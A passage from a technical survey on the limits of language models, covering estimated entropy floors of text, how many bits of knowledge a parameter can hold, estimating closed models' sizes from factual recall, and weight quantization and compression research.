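Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that the data constrain the floor only weakly. They trained small models that read text one byte at a time, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to results from 78 combinations of model size and training length. The typical error of the fit was 0.0193 bits with an assumed floor of 0.593 bits per byte, and 0.0200 with a floor of 0.638. Fitting the floor too reduced the error only to 0.0191, and made predictions for model sizes left out of the fit slightly worse than with 0.593.

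The team extrapolated the figure of 0.593 from the losses of publicly released models, and 0.638 is the actual loss of Kimi-K2-Base, the best model they tested under the same conditions. If 0.593 is the true floor, 0.044 bits per byte of Kimi-K2-Base's loss, or about 7%, is excess.

These numbers apply to educational web text and a context of at most 512 bytes, about 90 words. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated floors for two other collections of web text, with up to 1,024 tokens of context. The table converts all the figures to bits per byte and gives the excess as a percentage of the floor.

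| Text | Maximum context | Lowest measured loss | Estimated floor | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web text | 512 bytes | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) | 0.593 | 7.5% |
| Web text from August 2026 | 1,024 tokens | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) | 5% (0 to 28%) |
| Web text from 2019 (C4) | 1,024 tokens | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) | 0.555 (0.461 to 0.602) | 8% (0 to 31%) |

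For the August 2026 text, the fit alone allowed floors as high as 0.508 bits per byte. Two models had already achieved a lower loss, so the team capped the range at the lowest measured loss. The lowest estimates of the floor leave several times as much room for improvement as the central one. Similarly, if the floor for educational text were 0.5 instead of 0.593, Kimi-K2-Base's excess loss would be about three times as large.

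The estimated floor also depends on the choice of text. The team cleaned the August 2026 text in much the same way as C4, but its estimated floor is almost 0.1 bits lower, a difference more than twice Kimi-K2-Base's estimated excess on educational text. A floor for one collection therefore can't serve as a floor for another.

Badger and Neligeorge believe that getting accurate entropy estimates from ordinary language models currently takes too much computation to be feasible. They propose adding a second network that summarises a whole passage, including the part still to come, in a small set of numbers. The loss includes the bits needed to store this summary, so it is still a valid upper bound on entropy. In their experiments, these models compressed text better than ordinary Transformers for a similar amount of training, but the models had at most 250 million parameters.

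### Can a model show that it has reached the floor?

A model can be well calibrated and still have a loss above the minimum set by the true randomness of text. When a well-calibrated model gives tokens a probability of 70%, they come up 70% of the time, and its average uncertainty about the next token equals its loss. A model that ignores the context and gives each letter its overall frequency in English meets this standard perfectly, but its loss is 4.03 bits per letter, and a model that uses the context could be far less uncertain.

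Disagreement between models is more useful. Two perfect predictors would give identical probabilities, so models that disagree can't all be at the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting points and similar details. On the August 2026 text, this reduced the loss from 0.644 to 0.628 bits per byte. The individual models were therefore at least 0.016 bits per byte above the floor on average, whatever the floor is.

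This is only a minimum, because combining models doesn't remove the errors they share. Models that agree can therefore still have room for improvement. If the central estimate of the floor is right, the models' true excess was about 0.19 bits, twelve times what their disagreement showed.

### What a small excess leaves out

Even if a model were within 7% of the floor, it could still lack important abilities. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and that a model gives the correct token a probability of only 1 in 1,000, while a better model is almost certain of it. The weaker model's loss is about 10 bits higher on each of these tokens, which averages to 0.01 bits per token over the whole text. At 4.5 bytes per token, that is about 0.002 bits per byte, or a twentieth of Kimi-K2-Base's estimated excess and about 0.35% of its total loss. Two models could therefore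 have nearly the same loss even if only one of them could get these steps right.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining excess is mostly in difficult tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a reference model was about them, and compared models of increasing size. Disagreement shrank quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones. But a hard token may be unimportant, such as an obscure surname that has nothing to do with reasoning.

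A model can also get below the floor for a given context by obtaining more information. Majumdar divides the uncertainty in a task into a part that further information could remove and a part that depends on taste or judgment. For example, a model may be unsure of the date of a battle until it looks it up. The search changes the context, and the entropy of the answer given the new context may be close to zero. The floor for text without the search therefore does not limit a system that can search.

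The entropy of text also doesn't directly determine how much computation a learner needs to bring its loss close to that entropy. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the gap between the two takes about 50 times as much computation, but a new algorithm might halve it with no extra computation. The entropy limits how much the loss can improve at today's level of computation, but it doesn't set a minimum for the computation needed to match today's models.

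A fitted floor need not equal the true entropy either. A text may contain patterns that no feasible learner can find, as with the pseudorandom data in the previous section, and others that only current methods miss. A fit to the losses of existing models would treat both as irreducible, so a new method could go below the fitted value by learning the second kind.

### Training on checked answers

Predicting what people write is different from getting the right answer. Suppose that 10% of writers give the same wrong answer to a sum, and the rest get it right. A perfect predictor of their text gives the wrong answer a probability of 10%, and its average loss on the answer is 0.47 bits. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 90% of the time. If its developers then trained it on answers checked by a program until it was right 99% of the time, its loss on the human text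 would rise to 0.68 bits, even though it had become better at arithmetic.

A model could in principle be perfectly reliable at programming even though the exact text of programs is unpredictable, because a program only has to meet the specification to be correct. If 1,000 correct programs for a task are equally common, no predictor can predict which one a programmer wrote with an average loss below about 10 bits, but a model that always writes the same correct program will still pass every test. Majumdar makes the same point about programs that differ only in their variable names or layout.

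Majumdar also compared language models' top scores on different kinds of test. On the mathematics tests where the leading models' scores had bunched together, the best scores were nearly perfect. On most writing tests, the scores had bunched well below the maximum. This fits the idea that tasks with checkable answers have a higher ceiling, though low writing scores may partly reflect disagreement among the judges.

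Training on checked answers requires someone who can check them, and the model usually has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from it. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about a million attempts for each correct answer. The entropy of human text does not determine how often the model succeeds.

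## How much knowledge can a parameter hold?

Predicting text well requires facts as well as general patterns. A model cannot work out a person's date of birth by reasoning, so it has to store the date in its parameters.

A parameter that occupies b bits of memory can hold at most b bits of information. A model with P such parameters has only 2^(bP) possible settings. To recall any list of B random bits without error, it needs a different setting for each of the 2^B possible lists, so B can't exceed bP. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can therefore store at most 112 billion random bits, or 14 gigabytes. No architecture or training method can raise this limit for random bits, but real models store far less than it allows.

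### A single layer of weights

The perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, answers yes if the weighted total of its N inputs is above zero. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many random labels it can memorise. There are 2^P ways to label P random points with yes or no, and the perceptron can produce

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is all of them when P is at most N, and exactly half when P = 2N. With 1,000 weights, the perceptron can learn about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, but only 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines capacity as the halfway point, which is two labels, or 2 bits, per weight.

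The weights in this calculation are exact real numbers, which could in principle hold unlimited information. The perceptron can't use most of it, because nearly all small changes to the weights leave every label the same.

Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1988 by calculating what share of all weight settings fits the labels, and finding when that share shrinks to nothing. Her method also covers perceptrons that must get each label right by a safety margin κ, measured relative to the typical size of the total. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) gives her formula for the number of labels per weight:

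capacity = 1 / ∫ (z + κ)² φ(z) dz, with z running from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the standard bell curve. With no margin the capacity is 2, and with a margin of 1 it falls to 0.52. It can also fall below 2 if similar inputs need opposite labels, according to *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*.

In theory, a transformer can store far more in each parameter. Kajitsuka and Sato proved in 2025 that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N yes-or-no labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the counting bound still applies, so each of those parameters must hold about √N bits. A billion labels would take about 32,000 parameters of 32,000 bits each, whereas real models use 16 bits or fewer per parameter. At ordinary precision, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the information stored. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, part of a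 transformer can achieve this rate, storing F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F × log F.

### Fictional biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge language models store in practice. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random gender, date and city of birth, university, field of study and employer. There are 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 possible combinations, so describing one person takes 47.6 bits. They turned these facts into short biographies, choosing at random from 50 sentence templates for each attribute, and trained models from scratch on only these biographies.

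The count includes only the bits that carry facts. Identifying one of 263 equally likely employers, for example, takes 8.04 bits. A model that gives the right employer a probability of 100% has stored all 8.04 bits, one that gives it 50% has stored 7.04, and one that gives every employer the same probability has stored none. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names exist. For ten million people, this adds 4 bits per person and brings the total for all the facts to about 516 million bits.

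After models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for both deep and shallow models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about ten million people takes a model with about 258 million parameters. The perceptron's capacity is also 2 bits per weight, but the match may be a coincidence, since Cover's proof applies only to a single layer.

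The models could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer most questions about the other half, but only if the biographies had described each person in varied wording. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models memorised the facts but could answer hardly any questions about them.

Other conditions changed how much the models stored. Some of the figures below are calculated from the reductions that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

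| Condition | Bits of fact per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 8 bits per parameter (int8) | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits per parameter (int4) | 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts, 1,000 exposures | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with 7/8 of the text junk | about 0.05 |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | about 0.5 |

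Architecture mattered little after 1,000 exposures. The designs of LLaMA and Mistral, two families of open models, stored about as much as the older GPT-2 design. After 100 exposures, the GPT-2 design stored about 1.3 times as much as the other two, because one of their components is harder to train. The mixture-of-experts model used less than a tenth of its parameters to process each token, but stored facts in nearly all of them.

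The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing too rarely for the models to learn. It mainly slowed learning, since storage recovered to about 0.8 bits per parameter when the models saw the useful facts 1,000 times instead of 100. The marker worked like a website's name at the top of a page, and the models learned on their own that marked text was worth remembering.

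Rounding a model's parameters to 8 bits halves the memory they take up and loses almost no facts. Rounding to 4 bits halves the memory again but loses nearly two-thirds of the facts, so the 4-bit model holds fewer facts per gigabyte than the 8-bit one. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models after training, using one standard method, and they suggest that training models for 4-bit storage may work better.

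At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of facts, or 1.75 gigabytes. With 8-bit parameters, the model occupies 7 gigabytes, so the facts take up a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they put at up to 20.5 billion words. Their comparison is a guess, since it assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Storing the exact wording would take about 74 billion bits, at 0.6 bits per character and six characters per word.

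Filling such a model would take about 290 million biographies, each shown 1,000 times during training. At roughly 75 tokens per biography, that comes to 22 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion that Llama 3 8B was trained on. Real text probably repeats most obscure facts far fewer than 1,000 times.

### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount a model has memorised of a string is 704 bits minus its loss on that string, measured in bits. None of this can come from generalisation, because the strings have no pattern.

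The total memorised rose as the team added more strings, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used hardly any of the extra precision for storage.

The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of a text that the model can reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although their models also had to learn the sentence templates and connect each fact to a name however the sentence was worded. Their figure of 2 bits leaves out any capacity used for that. The amount of training also differed. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on 36,000 random strings, each string came up about 57,000 times. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter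 model could memorise 3.15 gigabytes of text, but it would hold less than that in usable facts.

More exposures alone probably don't explain the gap. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on random facts with the same form as "Paris, capital of, France". It allowed up to 40,000 exposures, tuned training much more thoroughly than earlier studies, and looked for the smallest model that recalled every fact in each dataset. On the six largest datasets, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

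Their main result is that the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suggest that large models may therefore store substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates imply. But this leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every entity. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the smallest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. With the table included, the capacity is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

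*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The number clearly depends on the task and the training. All of these measurements are lower bounds, since training may not find the best parameter values.

Even the highest of these figures leaves little room for memorising training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token in its training data. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model at capacity can reduce its loss further only by storing patterns that many passages share.

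### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Most leading companies keep the size of their models secret. If facts take up parameters, a model that knows more obscure facts should be larger. Bojie Li used this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) to estimate the sizes of closed models, first in April and again in a July revision.

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. A hard question might ask when a minor museum was founded or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. He sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing size. A question is in the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. In the July version, he fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and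 size explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, which agrees with the biography experiments.

The formula can be inverted to estimate a closed model's size from its score. To test this, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models, and the 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

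The April version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two other researchers reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to what Li's paper stated. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more, and distorted the line. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

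Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He showed that different scoring rules and reference models gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The July revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 flawed questions and reports estimates as ranges.

| Model | Estimated parameters (July) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
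| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The largest estimates are the least certain, because the line is fitted to very few open models above a trillion parameters. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably due to refusals rather than small size. Newer Claude Opus models more often decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts a refusal as not knowing.

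The method also assumes that developers train on similar text. The questions cover only a tiny sample of the facts a model stores, and Li finds that models mostly store facts that appear often in writing. If a developer left obscure web pages out of its training data, the test would underestimate the size of its models.

### Do small models know more each year?

Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but their recall of obscure facts has barely changed. Li estimates that open models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On his own test of obscure facts, scores across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 rose by 0.13 points a month at fixed size (95% range −0.04 to 0.33). According to another analysis, known as the densing law, models' capability per parameter doubles every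 three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that rate, scores on Li's test would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

This result is much better supported than the size estimates. The researchers who reran the April analysis still found almost no gain over time after controlling for developer and model family, changing the scoring and leaving out the reference models. Scores on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, were also nearly flat, though only ten models had suitable scores.

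The margin of error still allows for some improvement. At the top of Li's range, the parameters needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 1.8 each year, compared with 11 under the densing law. Refusals by newer models may also hide some progress.

A flat trend also doesn't show that models have reached their capacity. They may store few obscure facts because each one appears too rarely in the training data, or among too much junk. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that developers could help models store more of these facts by rewriting them in many ways and marking reliable sources. Developers may have had little reason to try, since most customers value better reasoning more than obscure facts.

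### Storage and skill

A limit on how many facts a model can store doesn't directly limit how well it can reason. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) shows this with models that pass their input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. On the biography task, these looped models and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. But on arithmetic expressions with 24 operations, looping a two-layer model six times raised its accuracy from 7.5% to 78%. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does about the same computation with far more parameters, reached only 35%. A looped model with 2.6 billion parameters also slightly outscored an ordinary one with 8 billion on two sets of hard mathematics problems.

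Reasoning needs some stored knowledge, such as the rules of arithmetic, but a short rule can cover endless cases. Nobody knows how many bits an expert's skills take up, so these measurements don't give a minimum size for a capable model.

The remaining room for improvement is easier to calculate for facts. Fourteen billion random bits take up at least 1.75 gigabytes, however they are stored. A model that stores 2 bits of fact in each 8-bit parameter could therefore shrink by at most a factor of four, or 0.6 OOMs, without losing any facts. Models trained on ordinary text probably store less than 2 bits of fact per parameter, so they could shrink somewhat more.

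Developers can also keep facts outside the model. A 1.75-gigabyte database fits on a phone, and disk space costs far less than the fast memory that holds a running model's parameters. A model that can search the database needs to store only enough to write the right query and use the result. Searching takes time, though, and a model may never look up a fact if nothing stored in its parameters indicates that the fact is relevant.

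## How far can a trained model be compressed?

In the biography experiments, models stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, but developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Part of the difference is redundancy. Most parameters are weights, the numbers that multiply a layer's inputs, and trained weights cluster around zero, so some bit patterns are much more common than others. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) gives 11 to 12 bits as the typical information content of a 16-bit weight. A code that restores every weight exactly would therefore save 25% to 31% of the memory, and saving more would require changing the weights.

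### Rounding a few weights

Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed levels. Suppose a layer contains the weights 0.30, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.21, and the allowed levels are the whole numbers from −3 to 3, which fit in 3 bits.

1. Choose a scale so that the largest weight lands on the top level: 0.30/3 = 0.10.
2. Divide by the scale, which gives 3, −1.2, 0.4 and −2.1, and round to 3, −1, 0 and −2.
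3. When the model runs, multiply by the scale again to get 0.30, −0.10, 0 and −0.20.

The errors are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The scale takes up memory too, so many weights share one. With a 16-bit scale for each block of 64 weights, a "4-bit" format uses 4.25 bits per weight. Labels can understate the size by more than that. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found that one publisher's "2-bit" versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, used 2.82 to 3.62 bits per parameter because they kept the most sensitive parts in higher precision.

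Outliers, values much larger than their neighbours, make rounding far less accurate. If the first weight were 3.0 instead of 0.30, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. With smaller blocks, each outlier affects fewer weights. Two common 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, use blocks of 16 and 32 values respectively.

Another remedy is to rotate the values before rounding them. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) multiply blocks of 32 values by a Hadamard matrix. This replaces each value with a sum of all 32, with varying signs, divided by √32. An outlier of 3.0 then adds or subtracts only about 0.53 in each position. They rotate both factors of a matrix product, so the rotations cancel and the product would be unchanged without rounding.

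A popular method called GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and, after each one, adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded to make up for the error.

### The fewest bits for a given error

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the least number of bits that any method needs to keep the error below a chosen level. If the weights follow a bell curve with variance σ², and D is the mean squared error, the minimum number of bits per weight is

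R = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

With no bits, the best method replaces every weight with zero, and the mean squared error D equals the variance of the weights, σ². Each extra bit per weight can at best halve the typical error, which divides D by four. Real weights don't follow a bell curve exactly, but rotating them brings them close to one, as *QTIP* (2024) points out.

Sukthanker and Cameron calculated the errors from simple rounding of weights that follow a bell curve, with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. The last column shows the result of applying Shannon's formula to these errors.

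| Levels | Error as a share of the variance | Bits used per weight | Fewest possible bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (ternary) | 18.7% | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| 4 (2-bit) | 14.6% | 2.125 | 1.39 |
| 8 (3-bit) | 3.8% | 3.125 | 2.36 |

Rounding each weight separately wastes at least half a bit per weight. A mixture of ternary and 3-bit layers gives a slightly lower error than using four levels (2 bits) for every weight, with the same memory.

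Methods that encode many weights together waste much less memory. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (2026) comes within 0.07 bits of Shannon's limit at 4 bits per value, so a perfect method would save less than 2% more memory. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) prove in *TurboQuant* that their method's error is at most about 2.7 times the lowest possible at any number of bits. That corresponds to a larger gap, about 0.7 bits per value, but their method needs no advance information about the data.

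An error in a weight matters more when the input it multiplies varies a lot. In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) worked out the fewest bits needed for a given error in a layer's output. The best strategy gives more bits to weights whose inputs vary more, counting only the variation that other inputs don't explain. GPTQ uses the same spacing between rounding levels for every column of weights, so the number of bits it wastes can be arbitrarily large. If half the inputs vary ten times as much as the other half, and all are independent, equal spacing uses about 1.2 extra bits per weight. WaterSIC adjusts the spacing for each column and stays within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit, whatever the inputs. The remaining gap comes from rounding weights one at a time.

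These theorems apply to bell-curve weights and small errors. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (2026) warns that such analysis can mislead below 2 bits. The theorems also don't determine how much error a model can tolerate, so that has to be measured experimentally. When Lifar and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 1B and then fine-tuned the scales, its loss rose by 0.015 nats at 4 bits per weight, 0.07 at 3 bits, 0.33 at 2 bits and 1.14 at 1 bit. For comparison, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that raising training computation from 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP lowers loss by about 0.07 nats. The loss of the larger Qwen3-8B rose by only 0.05 nats at about 2 bits.

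### Lower precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added precision to the Chinchilla formula. They trained 465 language models with 3 to 16 bits per value, and found that lower precision acts like having fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)).

P is the number of bits per weight, and γ is a fitted constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The first few bits matter most, and the last few add almost nothing.

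"Scaling Laws for Precision" (Kumar et al., 2024) reports that quantizing a model after training harms it more if it was trained on more data. This may be because such models store more information in each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. In the paper's formula, the added loss grows roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter and shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. Past some point, extra training data would make the compressed model worse.

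That finding may largely reflect how they set the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding hardly changed over about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply as the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model for different lengths, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and the damage after the learning rate had fallen was similar for all of them. This is good evidence that more data doesn't by itself make a model much harder to compress, though in a smaller model the damage still grew slowly with data.

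The idea of effective parameters has held up better, but it depends on the number format. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves for a simple model that rounding to evenly spaced levels reduces the effective model size, while floating-point rounding, whose error is proportional to the value, preserves it. Both kinds of rounding reduce the effective amount of data.

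### Training with 4-bit numbers

Developers can also let the model adapt to rounding while it trains. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, but the training process updates an unrounded copy of those weights. This improves the compressed model but doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. To reduce that, developers must also round the other numbers in the matrix multiplications, including the gradients, which determine how each weight should change.

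Kumar and colleagues estimated that 7 to 8 bits is the best precision for training, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. More recent 4-bit training runs have nearly matched higher-precision ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA test model (2025) | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1% for most of training, just over 1.5% near the end |
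| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| GPT-OSS-20B design | 20 billion | about 2 billion | 0.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% |

The first row comes from *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) and uses 8-bit training as the baseline, while the others use 16-bit. The next two rows come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth from Wang and colleagues. The last comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), whose developers had no complete 16-bit run to compare with, so they switched to 16-bit numbers at three points in training and continued for 74 billion tokens each time. This method could miss harm that a short period of 16-bit training doesn't repair.

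None of these models used 4-bit numbers throughout. Nemotron 3 Ultra kept the final 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit numbers in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. Short tests can miss such failures, and the ranking of the team's methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens.

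Wang and colleagues tried to steady weights near the boundary between two levels, which can jump back and forth even though their exact copies barely move. With such weights moved to the centre of their current level, training needed 5% extra steps to reach a target loss, instead of 20%. The experiment only simulated 4-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't show how much time the method would save.

Even a small increase in loss can offset much of the benefit of lower precision. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 1e24 FLOP run that ends with 1% more loss performs about as well as a run with half the computation. An increase of 0.4% is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the computation. If computing time is proportional to the number of bits, 4-bit arithmetic would be at most four times as fast as 16-bit, and a 1% increase in loss would cancel half of that advantage. The 7-to-8-bit optimum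 still looks more like a feature of the methods of 2024 than a limit on learning.

### Ternary and 1-bit models

A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Each choice among three values takes up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to store, so a model with such weights is called a "1.58-bit model". *Spectra* (2024) trained ternary and ordinary models on 300 billion tokens and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, with the same exponent, 0.26, for both. This suggests that a ternary model needs a constant multiple of an ordinary model's parameters to reach the same loss, at least up to 3.9 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

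*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. The model performed about as well as leading open models of similar size, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because those models had different training data and methods.

*1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison of three models that each take up about 7.8 gigabytes: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits, and 31 billion at 1 bit. All three were trained with the same data recipe, with 150 billion tokens for the 16-bit model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they scored 33%, 51% and 52%. The 1-bit model did best on most tests, though the 4-bit one was better at school mathematics (49% versus 45%). For the same number of tokens, the 1-bit model takes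 nearly eight times as much computation to train as the 16-bit one. The 1-bit model was also trained on only about five tokens per parameter, far fewer than most current models.

Some tests barely register the damage from very low precision. Sukthanker and Cameron found that leaving out steps of their 2-bit method barely changed a small model's average score on question-answering tests, but lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 43% to between 28% and 37%. Small errors are more likely to spoil an answer when the reasoning is long. The full method shrank a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 to 3.74 gigabytes and lowered its score on the same problems only from 97.5% to 94.8%.

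*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared 1-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. On one hard test, the 1-bit version solved 19% of problems on the first attempt and the 16-bit version solved 27%. With 50 attempts per problem, each version solved just over 70% at least once. Compression mainly made the model less reliable, which repeated attempts can make up for if there is a way to check the answers.

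### Training a smaller model instead

Rate-distortion limits apply to copying a particular set of weights. But a user usually cares only about what the model does, and a completely different set of weights might do the same job. At 1 bit per parameter, a network with a billion parameters takes up 125 megabytes. If it has learned only to add whole numbers, a program of a few hundred bytes can replace it.

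One way to get a smaller model is distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that actually came next. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes models with 120 and 30 billion parameters, each distilled from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, over a trillion tokens. Better training data and longer training can also make a small model match an older, larger one.

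The "densing law" describes the combined effect of such improvements. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to match it, divided by its own parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to the summary in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). A later estimate of the doubling time is 3.5 months.

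The main objection is that this rate depends on the choice of tests. Models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts, and Li concludes from this that newer models use their parameters more efficiently for language and reasoning, but not for storing facts. "Densing Law of LLMs" acknowledges that it can measure only relative density, and only on widely used benchmarks.

Developers can also raise benchmark scores with training data that resembles the tests. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers generated practice questions from the public training portions of many datasets and added them to the last 100 billion tokens of an earlier model's training. The model's score on the GPQA science questions rose from 31% to 42%, while its average in mathematics hardly changed. Such gains count fully towards density even if the model is no better at other things. The flat trend in factual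 recall may not last. The same developers raised a model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40% to 50% with practice questions based on Wikipedia.

### How much precision can still save

Going from 16 bits to 2 reduces memory by a factor of eight, or 0.9 OOMs, and going to 1 bit would save 1.2 OOMs. Scales reduce these savings, and lower precision also makes the model worse. Maskey and colleagues' fit gives an estimate of the net memory saving after adding enough parameters to restore the loss. The fit has the same form as Kumar and colleagues' formula, with γ = 3.32.

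| Bits per weight, with scales | Memory saved, same number of parameters | Memory saved, same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.25 | 3.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.25 | 7.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 1.25 | 12.8 times | 4.0 times |

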